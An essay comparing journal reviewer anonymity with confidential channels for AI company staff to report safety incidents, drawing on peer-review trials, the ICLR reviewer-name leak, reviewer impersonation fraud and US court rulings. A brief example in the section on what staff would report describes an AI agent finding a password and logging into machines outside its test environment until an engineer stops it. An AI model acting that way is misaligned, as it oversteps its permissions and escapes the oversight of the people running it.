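# Reviewer anonymity as a model for confidential AI safety reporting

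## What does reviewer anonymity hide, and from whom?

In peer review, a scholarly journal or conference asks outside experts, called reviewers, to assess a manuscript before it decides whether to publish. Traditionally, the author does not learn who the reviewers were. The editor picks the reviewers and so knows who they are, and also reads their reports and makes the decision.

AI companies have a problem that looks similar. Their employees sometimes learn of an accident with a model, or a worrying test result, before anyone outside the company does. An employee may want someone to act on this information without the employer finding out who passed it on. Here, "reporter" means a person who makes such a safety report, not a journalist. A regulator or an ombudsman could act as an intermediary between reporter and employer, as an editor does between reviewer and author. How far the analogy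 holds depends first on what journals hide.

### One manuscript, reviewed twice

Suppose that Mara sends a manuscript to a journal and the editor asks Tomas to review it. In single-anonymous review, as NISO's *Standard Terminology for Peer Review* (2023) defines it, everyone can see every name except that Mara cannot see Tomas's. (NISO is a US standards body. Older sources write "single-blind".)

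The editor and Tomas, the reviewer, can both see Mara's name on her manuscript. Tomas sends his report to the editor, who passes the text on to Mara without his name. *Confidentiality and Anonymity*, from the journal *Artificial Intelligence* (AIJ), warns reviewers that a data field in a PDF or Word file may identify its writer, and leaves it to them to remove it. Tomas can normally read the other reviews of the paper afterwards, but he does not learn who wrote them. *Identity, anonymity and confidentiality*, from the physics publisher IOP Publishing, also allows a reviewer's name to be disclosed to members of the journal's editorial board, who must keep it to themselves.

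In double-anonymous review, Tomas does not see Mara's name either. At NeurIPS (2026), a large machine-learning conference, authors enter their names in the submission form but must keep them out of the paper, the code and anything the paper links to. They cite their own earlier work as if a stranger had written it. The organisers reject papers that break the rule. They collect the names to check that no reviewer is judging a close colleague. Tomas may still guess that Mara wrote the paper. COPE's *Ethical Guidelines for Peer Reviewers* (2017) ask a reviewer who suspects the author's identity to tell the journal if the suspicion raises a conflict of interest.

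If the journal accepts the paper, Mara's name goes on it and her anonymity ends, but Tomas's typically continues. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journal editors, explained in its advice on a case that names are hidden from both sides to reduce bias during the review, while the reviewer stays anonymous afterwards because of a contract between the journal and its reviewers.

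In both versions, Tomas is anonymous to Mara, but the editor knows his name and has promised to keep it secret. The editor can therefore choose him for his expertise, write back with questions, and notice if his reports are careless. IOP Publishing reserves the right to demand proof of identity if it suspects that someone is reviewing under another person's name. What NISO calls triple-anonymized review is an exception, because the editor who makes the decision sees neither Mara's name nor Tomas's. Even then, the invitation has to reach Tomas, so his name is presumably in the journal's records.

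### The name and the manuscript

Both Tomas's name and Mara's manuscript are secret in this story. In *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process*, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) treats an unpublished manuscript as its authors' private property. Reviewers may not discuss it in public or appropriate its ideas before publication, and they should destroy their copies after submitting their reviews. NeurIPS forbids its reviewers to use ideas, code or results from a submission until these are public and the author has given the appropriate permission. The people best able to judge a manuscript are often working on the same problem, so IOP Publishing forbids reviewers to use what they read for "competitive advantage".

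Anonymity protects Tomas, the reviewer, from Mara, while the confidentiality of her manuscript protects her from him. The manuscript stops being secret when it is published, though the journal *Artificial Intelligence* keeps everything about the review of a rejected paper confidential permanently. Tomas's name can stay secret indefinitely unless he reveals it. *Artificial Intelligence* allows reviewers to introduce themselves to the author, while IOP Publishing tells them not to. Both kinds of secrecy have exceptions, usually for an allegation of fraud.

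### Anonymity, confidentiality, privilege and immunity

People often use these four words as if they were interchangeable, and a reporter who confuses them could get hurt.

A report is anonymous if its recipient does not know who sent it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes an AI lab with an internal channel for anonymous reports of noncompliance. If the channel works as labelled, the staff who read a report cannot tell which colleague wrote it. A report is confidential if the recipient knows who sent it and promises not to tell others, as with Tomas and the editor.

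Privilege is a legal right to withhold information from a court. The familiar example is what a client tells a lawyer to get legal advice. A privilege may be absolute or qualified, and a judge can set aside a qualified one when the need for the information is great enough. Journal editors use the word more loosely. ICMJE calls manuscripts "privileged communications", but it tells editors to refuse politely when third parties ask for reviews to use in legal proceedings, and to "do their best" not to hand them over under a subpoena. The phrase "do their best" suggests that editors have no firm legal privilege.

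Immunity is protection from punishment for what one reports. Suppose an engineer leaves a safety monitor switched off overnight and tells her company, which has promised not to discipline people who admit such mistakes. She is safe even if everyone knows her name. Tomas has anonymity without immunity. The journal hides his name from Mara but has no power to stop her from retaliating if she works it out.

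### When journals began to hide names

Nobody can say exactly when reviewer anonymity began. Madden (2000), in *When did peer review become anonymous?*, asked a number of long-established journals when they had adopted it, and none of the correspondents knew. An early trace comes from Edinburgh, where the Medical Society told readers in 1731 that expert members judged the papers it received and that authors did not learn those members' identities. Baldwin (2020), in *Peer Review*, quotes the notice but warns against reading the modern system back into it. Learned societies of that period vetted papers informally, mainly to protect their own reputations, and people generally did not expect anonymity.

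The better-documented turn to confidentiality, at the Royal Society of London, began with a plan for openness. In 1831 the polymath William Whewell proposed that two Fellows report on each paper and that the Society print their signed report. Whewell and the mathematician John Lubbock were the first to try, but they disagreed so sharply about the paper that they had trouble drafting anything both would sign. The Society printed only a few such reports before it abandoned the idea. It continued to use written reports but kept them and their writers' names confidential.

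Some reviewers welcomed anonymity. *Referee Reports*, Ferlier's guide to the Society's archive, cites a letter from the zoologist Edwin Ray Lankester, who was turning down a paper on bird anatomy by a man he liked. Lankester asked the Society to keep the letter private because he did not wish "to appear as the special instrument of pain to him". By the early twentieth century the Society was also using printed forms which stated that the papers sent to reviewers were confidential. These forms routinely carried the author's name. University of St Andrews' *1925* reproduces one, for a paper by the electrical engineer Hertha Ayrton.

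Candour became a prominent argument for reviewer anonymity in the 1970s, when critics attacked the secrecy. In 1974 the biochemist Jones complained in *New Scientist* that anonymity let jealous rivals mock or rob an author without fear of punishment. *From Manuscript Evaluation to Article Valuation* (Pontille and Torny, 2015) summarises the journal *Nature*'s reply that it would be disastrous if disappointed authors could contact reviewers directly, and that anonymity left room for harsh but well-founded criticism. Other defenders added that younger scholars, if named, would fear for their careers and write bland reports. In 1975 the dispute reached the US Congress. Representative John Conlan wanted the National Science Foundation, which funds research, to give grant applicants and the public the full text of its reviews, with the reviewers' names. As Baldwin recounts, the foundation answered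 that reviewers would not be candid unless it kept their identities confidential.

Hiding the author's name has a separate and shorter history. The *American Sociological Review* announced it as an experiment in 1955. The practice spread through the social sciences in the 1970s, partly because women in American learned societies pointed to the low acceptance rates of women's papers. The terms "single blind" and "double blind" were borrowed from clinical trials in the 1980s.

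### What an AI employee would have to report

A safety incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm, escaped control or came close to doing so. For example, an AI agent working on a routine coding task might find a password, log in to machines outside its test environment and keep going until an engineer stops it. Legal definitions are narrower, and they vary. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) is largely about the gaps between how frameworks define, monitor for and report incidents.

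A dangerous capability finding is a test result showing that a model could help cause severe harm, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. For example, an in-house trial might show that people with no training in biology get much further towards planning a biological weapon with the model's help than they could alone. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) lists three other such capabilities: autonomous cyberattacks, self-replication and strategic deception.

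A finding like this is awkward to pass on because the company owns the test and may regard the result as a trade secret, and because the prompts that drew out the dangerous answer could help an attacker. Mara's manuscript needed protection mainly so that nobody could steal her ideas, but this finding may also need it for the public's sake.

### Four questions for any reporting arrangement

Four questions help compare a reviewer with an employee who reports a safety concern: who knows their name, who must not learn it, what that person could do with it, and who owns the information being shared. The answers for the employee are provisional because they depend on the reporting channel and the applicable law.

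| | Journal reviewer | AI company employee |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows the name? | The editor, sometimes the editorial board | Nobody, if the report is anonymous. A safety team, lawyer or regulator, if it is confidential |
| Who must not learn it? | The author | The employer, or the managers whose decisions the report criticises |
| What could that person do with it? | Quarrel, bear a grudge, judge the reviewer's own work harshly later | Dismiss or sideline the employee, or sue over the disclosure |
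| Who owns the information? | The author, who sent it in willingly | Usually the employer, who may want it to stay inside |

Confidential AI safety reporting can be quite close to reviewer anonymity in what it hides and from whom. A regulator who receives a confidential report can, like a journal editor, check that the source is real, ask for more information and withhold the name. Knowing the name could matter more in AI than in publishing, because a recipient who cannot tell who is writing has fewer ways to spot a false report. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) collects experts' views on incidents involving AI agents, and those experts raised the possibility of attacks on the reporting process itself.

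A reporter usually has more at stake than a reviewer, because the reporter risks angering the employer who pays their salary. An angry author can do a reviewer real damage, but it is usually slow and indirect, and the author seldom pays the reviewer's salary. The reporter also can't count on legal protection. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that US whistleblower protections are generally weaker for private-sector employees, and that releasing a model in breach of the company's own safety policy may not break any existing law.

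The comparison is weakest on the fourth question. Mara gave her manuscript to the journal because she wanted a verdict on it, and what Tomas writes about it goes back to her, so he can keep both secrets. An employee who reports to an outside body gives the employer's information to someone the employer did not choose. The employee could not report at all if they guarded that information as strictly as a reviewer guards a manuscript. Journal rules don't address this conflict because it does not arise in publishing. Reporting within the company reduces the conflict, but then the intermediary works for the company, which must not learn the employee's name.

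### Has anyone proposed this for AI?

Vishwarupe and colleagues come close to proposing such a system. They want NeurIPS to demand better evidence from papers claiming that a leading AI model is safe enough, with a confidential panel of five to seven people for evidence too sensitive to publish. A trusted host, such as a national AI safety institute, would receive the material and know who the authors are, as an editor does. The panel would see only a package with the authors' names removed, and its members would sign their public statement by role rather than by name. The scheme would start with at most five papers per conference cycle. It covers claims that authors choose to submit and makes no provision for an employee who thinks the company's claim is false.

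*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), which covers developers' reports about their own models, suggests that anonymized reports are probably better suited to other developers and experts than to government. That would put government in something like the editor's position, but the reports would hide a company's name rather than a worker's. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) draws on cases of whistleblowers in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020, and recommends letting people report anonymously. This goes further than journals do, since editors don't accept reviews from strangers.

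It is hard to find a published scheme that would treat an AI company employee's report the way a journal treats a review. The comparison therefore has to draw on publishers' rules and the history of peer review, as well as work on AI incidents and whistleblowing.

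## Does hiding a name make people more candid?

The usual defence of anonymous review is that reviewers would hold back if authors knew who they were. The National Science Foundation made this argument to Congress in 1975, and some courts have accepted it. By the 1990s medical journals were testing it by choosing at random which reviewers would lose their anonymity. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a meta-analysis covering biomedical journals, found seven randomised trials of some form of open review.

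Researchers have studied candour indirectly, by measuring the quality and tone of reviews, how often reviewers recommend rejection, and how many people agree to review. They can't measure it directly because they would need to know what a reviewer thought but left out.

### When authors learn the reviewer's name

*Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews* (van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues, 1999) reports a trial at the *BMJ*, a large general medical journal, using 125 consecutive papers from early 1998. Each paper went to two reviewers. A computer program randomly chose one of them, and the journal asked that reviewer for permission to reveal their name to the author. The other reviewer stayed anonymous. Two editors who did not know which reviewer had been asked then scored both reviews from 1 to 5.

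The anonymous reviews averaged 3.06 and the named ones 3.09. The team had decided beforehand that a gap of less than 0.4 would not matter to an editor, and the result was precise enough to rule out a gap of 0.4 or more. Named reviewers were slightly more likely to recommend publication, but this could easily have been chance.

The effect on willingness to review was clearer. Among the reviewers first invited, 35% of those who would have to be named declined, compared with 23% of those who could stay anonymous. The difference was barely statistically significant, and its true size could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 24 percentage points. Of the 44 people who declined to review under their own name, only nine gave opposition to open review as their main reason.

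A later trial at a psychiatry journal offers more support for the candour argument. The editor asked 322 reviewers whether they would let authors learn their names, and 245 agreed. The journal then decided at random whether to reveal the reviewer's name for each review. Signed reviews scored a little higher for quality (3.35 against 3.14) and courtesy (4.51 against 4.27). They also took longer to write, about two hours instead of an hour and forty minutes. However, reviewers who signed recommended rejection 18% of the time, compared with 33% for anonymous reviewers.

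That gap in rejections is the best sign in these trials that people soften their verdicts when the author will know who they are. But without an independent verdict on the papers, we can't tell whether the signed reviewers went easy on weak papers or the anonymous ones were too hard on decent ones. The findings on quality are more consistent. *The academic impact of Open Science*, a review of the wider literature, concludes that naming reviewers generally has neutral to positive effects.

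However, quality scores are a poor test of candour. Van Rooyen and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring method could not measure whether a review was accurate. A reviewer who spotted a fatal error but did not mention it could still have scored well by being constructive about everything else.

By its next trial, the *BMJ* was routinely giving authors their reviewers' names. Van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans (2010), in *Effect on peer review of telling reviewers*, tested whether reviewers would behave differently if their signed reports might also appear on the journal's website. Authors learned the reviewer's name in both groups, so the trial measured the effect of publicity, not anonymity. Across 471 papers, review quality hardly differed, but reviewers who were told their reports might be posted spent 25 minutes longer on average. More than half of the people approached (568 of 1,039)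 declined to take part before learning which group they would be in, so it is unknown how many declined because their reports might be posted.

The *BMJ* also looked for retaliation. It sent a "yellow card" with each paper so that reviewers and authors could tell the editor in confidence about any harm that open review had caused. The journal received one report in nearly five years. Van Rooyen and colleagues point out that general medicine has a very wide pool of reviewers, so feuds are less likely than in a small field.

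### When reviewers can see each other

At many computer science conferences, the reviewers of a paper discuss it in an online forum before the decision. A junior reviewer may then worry more about a famous professor reviewing the same paper than about the author.

*A Randomized Controlled Trial on Anonymizing Reviewers to Each Other* (Rastogi, Song and colleagues, 2024) tested this at the 2022 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, which received 701 papers. The researchers randomly split the papers and reviewers into two halves. Reviewers of the same paper could see one another's names in one half but not in the other. In both halves, the names were hidden from authors but known to the senior reviewer who oversaw each discussion.

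Reviewers posted slightly more when their names were hidden (0.53 posts per paper against 0.46), but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Almost all of it came from senior reviewers. Students and postdocs, who supposedly have the most to fear, posted about as often either way.

Senior reviewers had more influence when reviewers' names were visible. Among papers with both junior and senior reviewers, the final decision was closest to a senior reviewer's original score 50% of the time when names were visible and 40% when they were hidden. Politeness, as scored by a language model, did not differ between the two conditions.

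The researchers also surveyed the reviewers, though fewer than a quarter answered. Those who could see each other's names reported feeling slightly more comfortable expressing their opinions, but the difference was not significant. Even so, when asked what should decide the policy, respondents ranked reviewers' feeling of safety first. Twelve of 167 said they had experienced dishonest behaviour because reviewers could see each other's names, nearly always at another venue. Some described a reviewer who had a hidden connection to the authors and passed on the other reviewers' names.

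### The ICLR leak

In November 2025 a software bug exposed the names of thousands of reviewers for the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference. The bug was in OpenReview, a reviewing website that many AI conferences share. It could reveal the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs, who oversee a paper's reviews and recommend a decision. ICLR learned of the bug on the morning of 27 November, and OpenReview fixed it within about an hour. By then someone had already collected the names for more than 10,000 ICLR papers, 45% of the total, and the list was circulating online. Early the next morning the organisers found a commenter publicly naming reviewers on the pages of 600 papers.

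The organisers heard almost immediately of possible attempts at collusion between authors and reviewers. They also found that third parties were harassing, intimidating and trying to bribe reviewers. ICLR later wrote in a retrospective that reviewers had felt pressured to change their scores.

The bug had existed since the start of the discussion period, about three weeks earlier. During this period, authors reply to their reviews and reviewers may revise them. ICLR had reports that people might have been exploiting the bug since 11 November. If a reviewer had raised a score from 4 to 6 during those weeks, the organisers had no reliable way to tell whether the author had persuaded the reviewer or somebody had made a threat.

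The organisers therefore restored every review and score to its state at the start of the discussion, and froze the discussion so that nobody could influence reviewers any further. They also gave each paper a new area chair, because the old chair's name might have leaked and bribing or threatening that person could have decided the outcome. Starting again with new reviewers would have been simpler, but they thought it would create an unreasonable amount of work and disrupt other conferences.

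This hurt people who had done nothing wrong. Reviewers who had changed their minds for good reasons lost their revised scores, and the new area chairs had to read each discussion and judge where it would have ended. According to ICLR, the relationship between reviewers' opinions and acceptances was similar to that of earlier years, which suggests the repair worked reasonably well.

The conference also banned members of its own community who had taken part in collusion, threats or harassment, and rejected their papers. Many cases involved people outside that community, to whom a ban presumably mattered much less. NeurIPS's *Reaffirming our Code of Conduct* warned that anyone who retaliated against a reviewer could be removed from the conference, banned from future ones and referred to their institution.

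The damage was smaller at ACL Rolling Review, a reviewing service for computational linguistics. Its *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* (2025) describes nine affected papers. The service replaced the chairs whose names had leaked, partly to protect them from retaliation for negative recommendations, although it had no evidence that the papers' authors had looked up the names.

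The leak makes reviewers' fear of exposure hard to dismiss. But most of what ICLR describes is pressure to change decisions that were still open, rather than revenge for decisions already made. ICLR also didn't report how many cases there were, so the risk to any one reviewer is unknown.

The leak is nearly useless as evidence about candour, because the reviewers wrote their original reviews believing their names were secret, and no comparable group expected to be named. The scores they changed later might have shown how people behave under pressure, but honest changes of mind were mixed in with the effects of bribes and threats.

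### Anonymous reports at work

Employees who report problems to their own company resemble AI staff more closely than reviewers do. US public companies have had to provide internal reporting systems since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 of these companies. They suggest that some employees will report only if they can stay anonymous, for instance because their supervisor is part of the problem or they fear retaliation.

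Companies with more internal reports later had fewer and smaller government fines and serious lawsuits. Stubben and Welch (2018) explain this in an earlier article, *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, by saying that a high number of reports reflects managers' efforts to catch problems early and need not mean that the company has more problems. This is a correlation, so well-run companies may simply attract more reports and fewer lawsuits.

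Newer figures come from NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026). NAVEX sells reporting systems, and its data cover 2.37 million reports made to 4,052 organisations in 2025. At the median organisation, 55% of reports were anonymous. Safecall (2026), another provider, gives a figure of 56%. Safecall's share has risen since 2019, while NAVEX's is lower than in the early 2010s.

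These shares show that many people use anonymity when a company offers it, but not how many of them would have stayed silent if they had needed to give their names. The share also varies with the subject of the report. Across all the reports in NAVEX's data, 43% of complaints about incivility at work were anonymous, but only 7% of warnings about an imminent threat to people, animals or property were.

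Anonymity makes a report harder to investigate. An editor who doesn't understand a review can write to the reviewer, but a company with questions about an anonymous report can get an answer only if the reporter logs in again. At the median organisation in 2025, reporters came back to 31% of anonymous reports, up from 26% the year before but below the 2019 peak of 36%.

Investigators are also less likely to uphold anonymous reports. At the median organisation, they found 34% of anonymous reports at least partly correct, compared with 50% of named reports. The real gap may be wider, because NAVEX leaves out reports with too little information to reach a conclusion, and anonymous reports seem more likely to be excluded for this reason.

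The route a report takes complicates this comparison. These are NAVEX's median figures for 2025:

| Route | Share of reports that were anonymous | Share upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Web form | 71% | 39% |
| Telephone hotline | 50% | 33% |
| Other, generally in person | 3% | 60% |

Web reports hold up more often than hotline reports, the opposite of what we would expect if anonymity alone decided whether a report held up. Perhaps people give more detail when they have time to write, or use the two routes for different kinds of complaint.

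The people who receive the reports may also account for part of the gap. *Study shows anonymous whistle-blowers less likely to be believed* (2010) describes research with serving members of audit committees, the company directors who oversee internal reporting. They often took no action on an anonymous allegation, even of a very serious accounting breach, but often put significant resources into investigating the identical allegation when it came with a name. The University of New Hampshire's *Anonymous Whistle-Blowing Systems Are Often Dysfunctional, New Research Finds* (2010) adds that directors found an allegation less credible when it threatened their own reputations.

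### Which findings could apply to AI staff?

In every reviewer trial, the editor or a senior reviewer knew who had written each review, so the anonymous reviews were really confidential reports. NAVEX's workplace figures showing low follow-up and a lower share of reports upheld, by contrast, describe anonymous reports whose recipients didn't know the name either. A confidential channel for AI staff could largely avoid these problems, because the intermediary could ask questions and vouch for the source.

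The *BMJ*'s finding about refusals probably applies to AI staff, and the effect may well be larger. Some reviewers backed out when the worst they could normally expect was a colleague's resentment. An AI employee could lose a job and shares or options in the company. Silence also does more harm. A journal that loses one reviewer can invite another, and the psychiatry journal may not have lost much, since the reviewers who refused to sign wrote worse reviews than the others. If the only engineer who saw a model get out of its test environment keeps quiet, there may be nobody else to ask.

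The findings on quality are less useful here because they concern people who had already agreed to write and were mostly judging someone else's work. A safety report is often a claim of fact, such as that a test was run and gave a certain result. An investigator with access to the model could rerun the test without knowing who reported it, so anonymity might do less harm to such a report than to a complaint about a manager's behaviour. Most workplace reports are closer to the complaint. In Stubben and Welch's data, 55% concerned personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination.

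Rastogi and colleagues' finding on seniority could matter inside an AI company, for example when a team argues over whether a test result is serious enough to delay a release. Hiding names might stop the most senior person's view from counting for too much. Anonymity would be harder to maintain than at a conference, because close colleagues can often guess who is writing from what the writer knows.

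The reviewer evidence is least reassuring for AI staff on the question of retaliation. The *BMJ* heard of only one case of harm, but its reviewers had agreed to be named, and the authors they judged were not their employers. ICLR's reviewers had not agreed to be named, but their conference could still restore the old scores and ban some of the offenders. An intermediary that leaked an AI employee's name could not take it back, and might have no power to punish the employer for using it. Formal complaints may not help much either, since investigators upheld only 16% of retaliation claims in NAVEX's 2025 data. Some of the rest were presumably unfounded, but retaliation is also easy to disguise as an ordinary performance decision.

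## When may a reviewer be named?

The ICLR reviewers lost their anonymity through a software bug. Journals also disclose reviewers' names deliberately, mainly when someone alleges misconduct or a court demands the name. Editors handle allegations under their journal's rules. Courts apply the general law of evidence, and none of the courts discussed below has given journal reviewers a special privilege.

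### Allegations of misconduct

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) accepts that an editor may have to break confidentiality when someone alleges dishonesty or fraud. The editor should tell the author or reviewer concerned first. Without such an allegation, a journal that promises anonymity needs the reviewer's written permission to reveal their name to anyone.

Suppose Mara complains that the reviewer of her manuscript recommended rejection and then published her method. The editor can look up the reviewer, Tomas, compare his new paper with her manuscript and ask him to explain, without telling Mara who he is. If his answer is unconvincing, the editor may need to name him to his university, which can inspect his records and discipline him.

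The ICMJE rule would allow this. It requires only an allegation, sets no standard of proof and does not specify who may be given the name. Tomas would be warned but could not block the disclosure. A careful editor would presumably name him to the university and not to Mara, but the rule leaves that to the editor.

Outsiders sometimes ask for names too. In one case brought to COPE, a journal had published an article about how someone's employment ended. Two years later, a lawyer who was suing the employer obtained the reviewers' comments, wanted to speak to the reviewers, and threatened the journal with a subpoena, a formal legal demand for evidence. COPE's advisers thought the journal had no duty to answer a threat. They suggested waiting for a real subpoena from a court with power over the journal, which could then comply or ask the court to cancel it. They were also concerned that giving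 in to one person with a good reason would make it harder to refuse the next.

COPE was only slightly more accommodating when the request came from government investigators. A journal had found that almost all the reviews of several articles were fabricated, and two government agencies wanted to see the files. The advisers thought editors should cooperate with legitimate investigations, but only after receiving a subpoena or its equivalent as proof that the investigation was official. They also recommended that journals warn authors and reviewers in advance that a legal investigation may override confidentiality. In both cases the advice came from a few members of COPE's council and is not formal guidance.

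The second journal had the further problem that it could not confirm who was behind the reviewers' email addresses, so it had no reliable names to give.

### Ninety-four false reviewers

Conferences that use OpenReview, the website behind the ICLR leak, have had the same trouble on a larger scale. *Identity Theft in AI Conference Peer Review* (Shah, Bok and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenReview staff found 94 reviewer profiles with false identities at several AI conferences, in investigations between February and April 2024 and again in April 2025.

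To commit the fraud, a researcher signed up to review under another scientist's name, listing that scientist's employer and publications but giving an email address that the impostor controlled. The organisers checked the publications, which were real, and accepted the reviewer. The impostor then tried to get assigned to their own paper, for example by listing it among the papers they wanted to review. If this succeeded, they gave it a favourable review. Some people created several false reviewers to improve their chances, and others traded favours with a partner.

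All 94 profiles had passed an email check, in which somebody clicked a link sent to the address. Ninety-two of the addresses were at reputable universities. Many universities let members and visitors create extra addresses, so an impostor could make one that resembled a colleague's name. Shah and colleagues do not report how many papers got into a conference this way.

An editor can vouch for a reviewer only if the reviewer's name is their own. These organisers had a name for every reviewer, but in 94 cases the reviewer was using somebody else's. An intermediary for AI safety reports would face the same risk, because a person with a grudge could send a false warning in an engineer's name. A working company email address would not rule this out.

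Shah and colleagues suggest stronger checks. A conference could require reviewers to use the same account they used to submit their earlier papers, or ask an established researcher to vouch for a newcomer. It could also compare the internet addresses people log in from. These checks would help catch impostors, but they would also give the intermediary more information about honest people, which a hacker could steal or a court could demand.

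### How a court weighs a request for a name

The court cases here are all American. Before a US trial, in a stage called discovery, each side can demand relevant documents and testimony from the other. Either side can also subpoena evidence from outsiders, such as a journal. Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a judge limit these demands when they would do more harm than good, and judges have turned it into a balancing test.

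Suppose that Mara's paper linked a heart drug to strokes and that patients are now suing the manufacturer. The manufacturer sends the journal a subpoena for Tomas's name, hoping that he had doubts about the paper. A judge would ask roughly these questions:

1. Is the name relevant? It has to bear on something the two sides are disputing, such as whether the drug causes strokes. Curiosity about why the journal accepted the paper is not enough.
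2. How much does the manufacturer need it? Information at the heart of a claim counts for more than information that would merely embarrass a witness.
3. Could the manufacturer learn the same thing elsewhere? It might question Mara or the editor, or hire its own experts to criticise the paper.
4. What harm would disclosure do? Tomas could get dragged into the lawsuit, and other reviewers might become less frank or stop reviewing. Judges give more weight to harm that affects society than to purely private inconvenience.
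5. Is the journal a stranger to the lawsuit? Courts are more reluctant to burden an outsider than one of the parties.

The judge then weighs the need for the name against the harm of revealing it. As a middle course, the judge can issue a protective order, which would let the manufacturer's lawyers see the name but forbid them to share it.

All this happens long after Tomas has written his review, so the editor who invites him can't tell him how it would turn out. Even a qualified privilege would give him more certainty.

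### A rumour about a solar-cell patent

The best-known case about a reviewer's name is *Solarex Corp. v. Arco Solar, Inc.* (1988), from the US District Court for the Eastern District of New York. In May 1975 two physicists at the University of Dundee sent a manuscript about amorphous silicon to *Physical Review Letters*. One reviewer urged the journal to publish it at once. The other wanted more measurements, and the editor rejected the manuscript. The physicists took it to a British journal, which published it that November. Meanwhile, on 28 July, the electronics company RCA applied for a patent on a device made with amorphous silicon.

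Years later Solarex, which held a licence to RCA's patent, sued its competitor Arco for infringing it. Arco had heard a rumour that the critical reviewer had ties to RCA, and it subpoenaed the journal's publisher, the American Physical Society, for the reviewer's name. The name might have helped Arco challenge the patent. The patent would be invalid if the reviewer had circulated the manuscript so widely that the invention was already public when RCA applied. It would be unenforceable if the reviewer had shown the manuscript to RCA's inventors and they had hidden this from the Patent Office.

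The Society asked for a new qualified privilege to protect reviewers' names, but Magistrate Judge Allyne Ross declined to create one. Privileges keep evidence from courts, so judges are slow to add new ones, and the traditional ones protect close relationships such as the one between lawyer and client. Ross also saw no need for a privilege when the balancing test could decide the issue.

Ross weighed the competing interests and ruled against Arco. Arco admitted that it had no factual basis for the rumour. The reviewer had received the manuscript in confidence, and showing it to a few colleagues would not have counted as publication in patent law. The Society had no part in the patent dispute and had already handed over nearly its whole file, removing only what would identify the reviewer. Ross also rejected a protective order, because future reviewers would still have reason to fear exposure,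 but added that one might be appropriate for a party that showed a greater need.

The evidence that naming reviewers would cause harm was fairly weak. Two of the Society's officers swore that reviewers needed anonymity to be candid, and Arco offered no evidence against this. An opponent today could cite the *BMJ* trial, in which naming reviewers did not make their reviews worse, though it seemed to put some people off reviewing.

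### Pfizer and the "intellectual signature"

A reviewer can sometimes be identified even after their name is removed. This was an issue in *In re Bextra & Celebrex Marketing Sales Practices & Product Liability Litigation* (2008), decided by the US District Court for the District of Massachusetts. Patients were suing the drug company Pfizer over two arthritis drugs, and Pfizer subpoenaed the *New England Journal of Medicine* for its files on at least eleven articles about the drugs and on any the journal had rejected. By the time of the hearing, Pfizer had dropped its request for internal comments and was not seeking reviewers' names, but it still wanted everything the editors had sent to authors, including reviewers' comments.

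The journal argued that these comments could identify reviewers even with their names removed, because in a small field an opinion may be a recognisable "intellectual signature". For instance, colleagues might recognise a reviewer who objects to the same statistical shortcut in every paper. The judge found the journal's evidence persuasive, and Pfizer had not contradicted it.

One weakness in this argument is that the authors had already read the comments and were free to share them, and Pfizer had obtained some this way. Many of the people best able to recognise a reviewer's style had therefore already had the chance to do so. The judge still thought that handing over the comments wholesale would damage the journal's work.

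Some steps of the test favored Pfizer. The comments were relevant, since Pfizer could use them to challenge the authors as witnesses. The judge also accepted that collecting them from each author would be much more work, and that Pfizer did not know who had written the rejected papers. But the comments had limited value as evidence, because the lawsuits were largely about what Pfizer knew or should have known from published research, and it had never seen the comments. It could also hire its own experts to find flaws in the articles. The judge gave special weight to the fact that the journal was not a party to the lawsuits, and ruled against Pfizer. In the same month, a federal court in Illinois refused to enforce nearly identical subpoenas against two other medical journals.

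### When the publisher is a rival

Unlike the American Physical Society and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the National Strength and Conditioning Association (NSCA) had something to gain from the lawsuit that reached it. It publishes a research journal and also earns money by certifying fitness trainers, in competition with the exercise company CrossFit. In 2013 its journal published a study of a ten-week CrossFit programme. According to the study, nine of the 54 participants dropped out because of "overuse or injury". CrossFit said this was false and sued the NSCA in federal court for false advertising.

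In *CrossFit, Inc. v. National Strength and Conditioning Association* (2015), the US District Court for the Southern District of California refused CrossFit's request for the names of the NSCA's reviewers. CrossFit wanted the names because it suspected the NSCA of choosing people who disliked CrossFit's methods. The reviewers were volunteers who had commented on the manuscript and had not collected the data. The NSCA stated that it had already disclosed all communication between the reviewers and the authors, and CrossFit did not dispute this. CrossFit could also question the editors about how they had picked the reviewers, and ask about the reviewers' general qualifications, as long as the answers did not identify them.

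The judge allowed CrossFit to ask again if it found better evidence, and acknowledged that the NSCA, unlike the publisher in *Solarex*, was a party to the lawsuit.

The clearest signs of pressure on the authors involved the editors, whose names CrossFit already knew. American Spa's *NSCA Article Included False Injury Data About CrossFit, Judge Rules* describes a later ruling in the same lawsuit, in which the judge found that a reasonable person could conclude that the NSCA had pressed the authors to add data unfavourable to CrossFit. The editor-in-chief had reminded the authors that the journal could still reject the paper.

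CrossFit got the names through a different lawsuit. The NSCA had sued CrossFit, its founder Greg Glassman and two others for defamation in a California state court, partly because they had accused it of corrupting the study's review. Retraction Watch's *Judge orders journal to identify peer reviewers* reports that the NSCA claimed a journalist's right to protect its sources. In December 2017, a retired judge whom the court had appointed to handle disputes over evidence rejected the claim and ordered the NSCA to give up the names. CrossFit (2018) also sought documents on how the NSCA had selected the reviewers.

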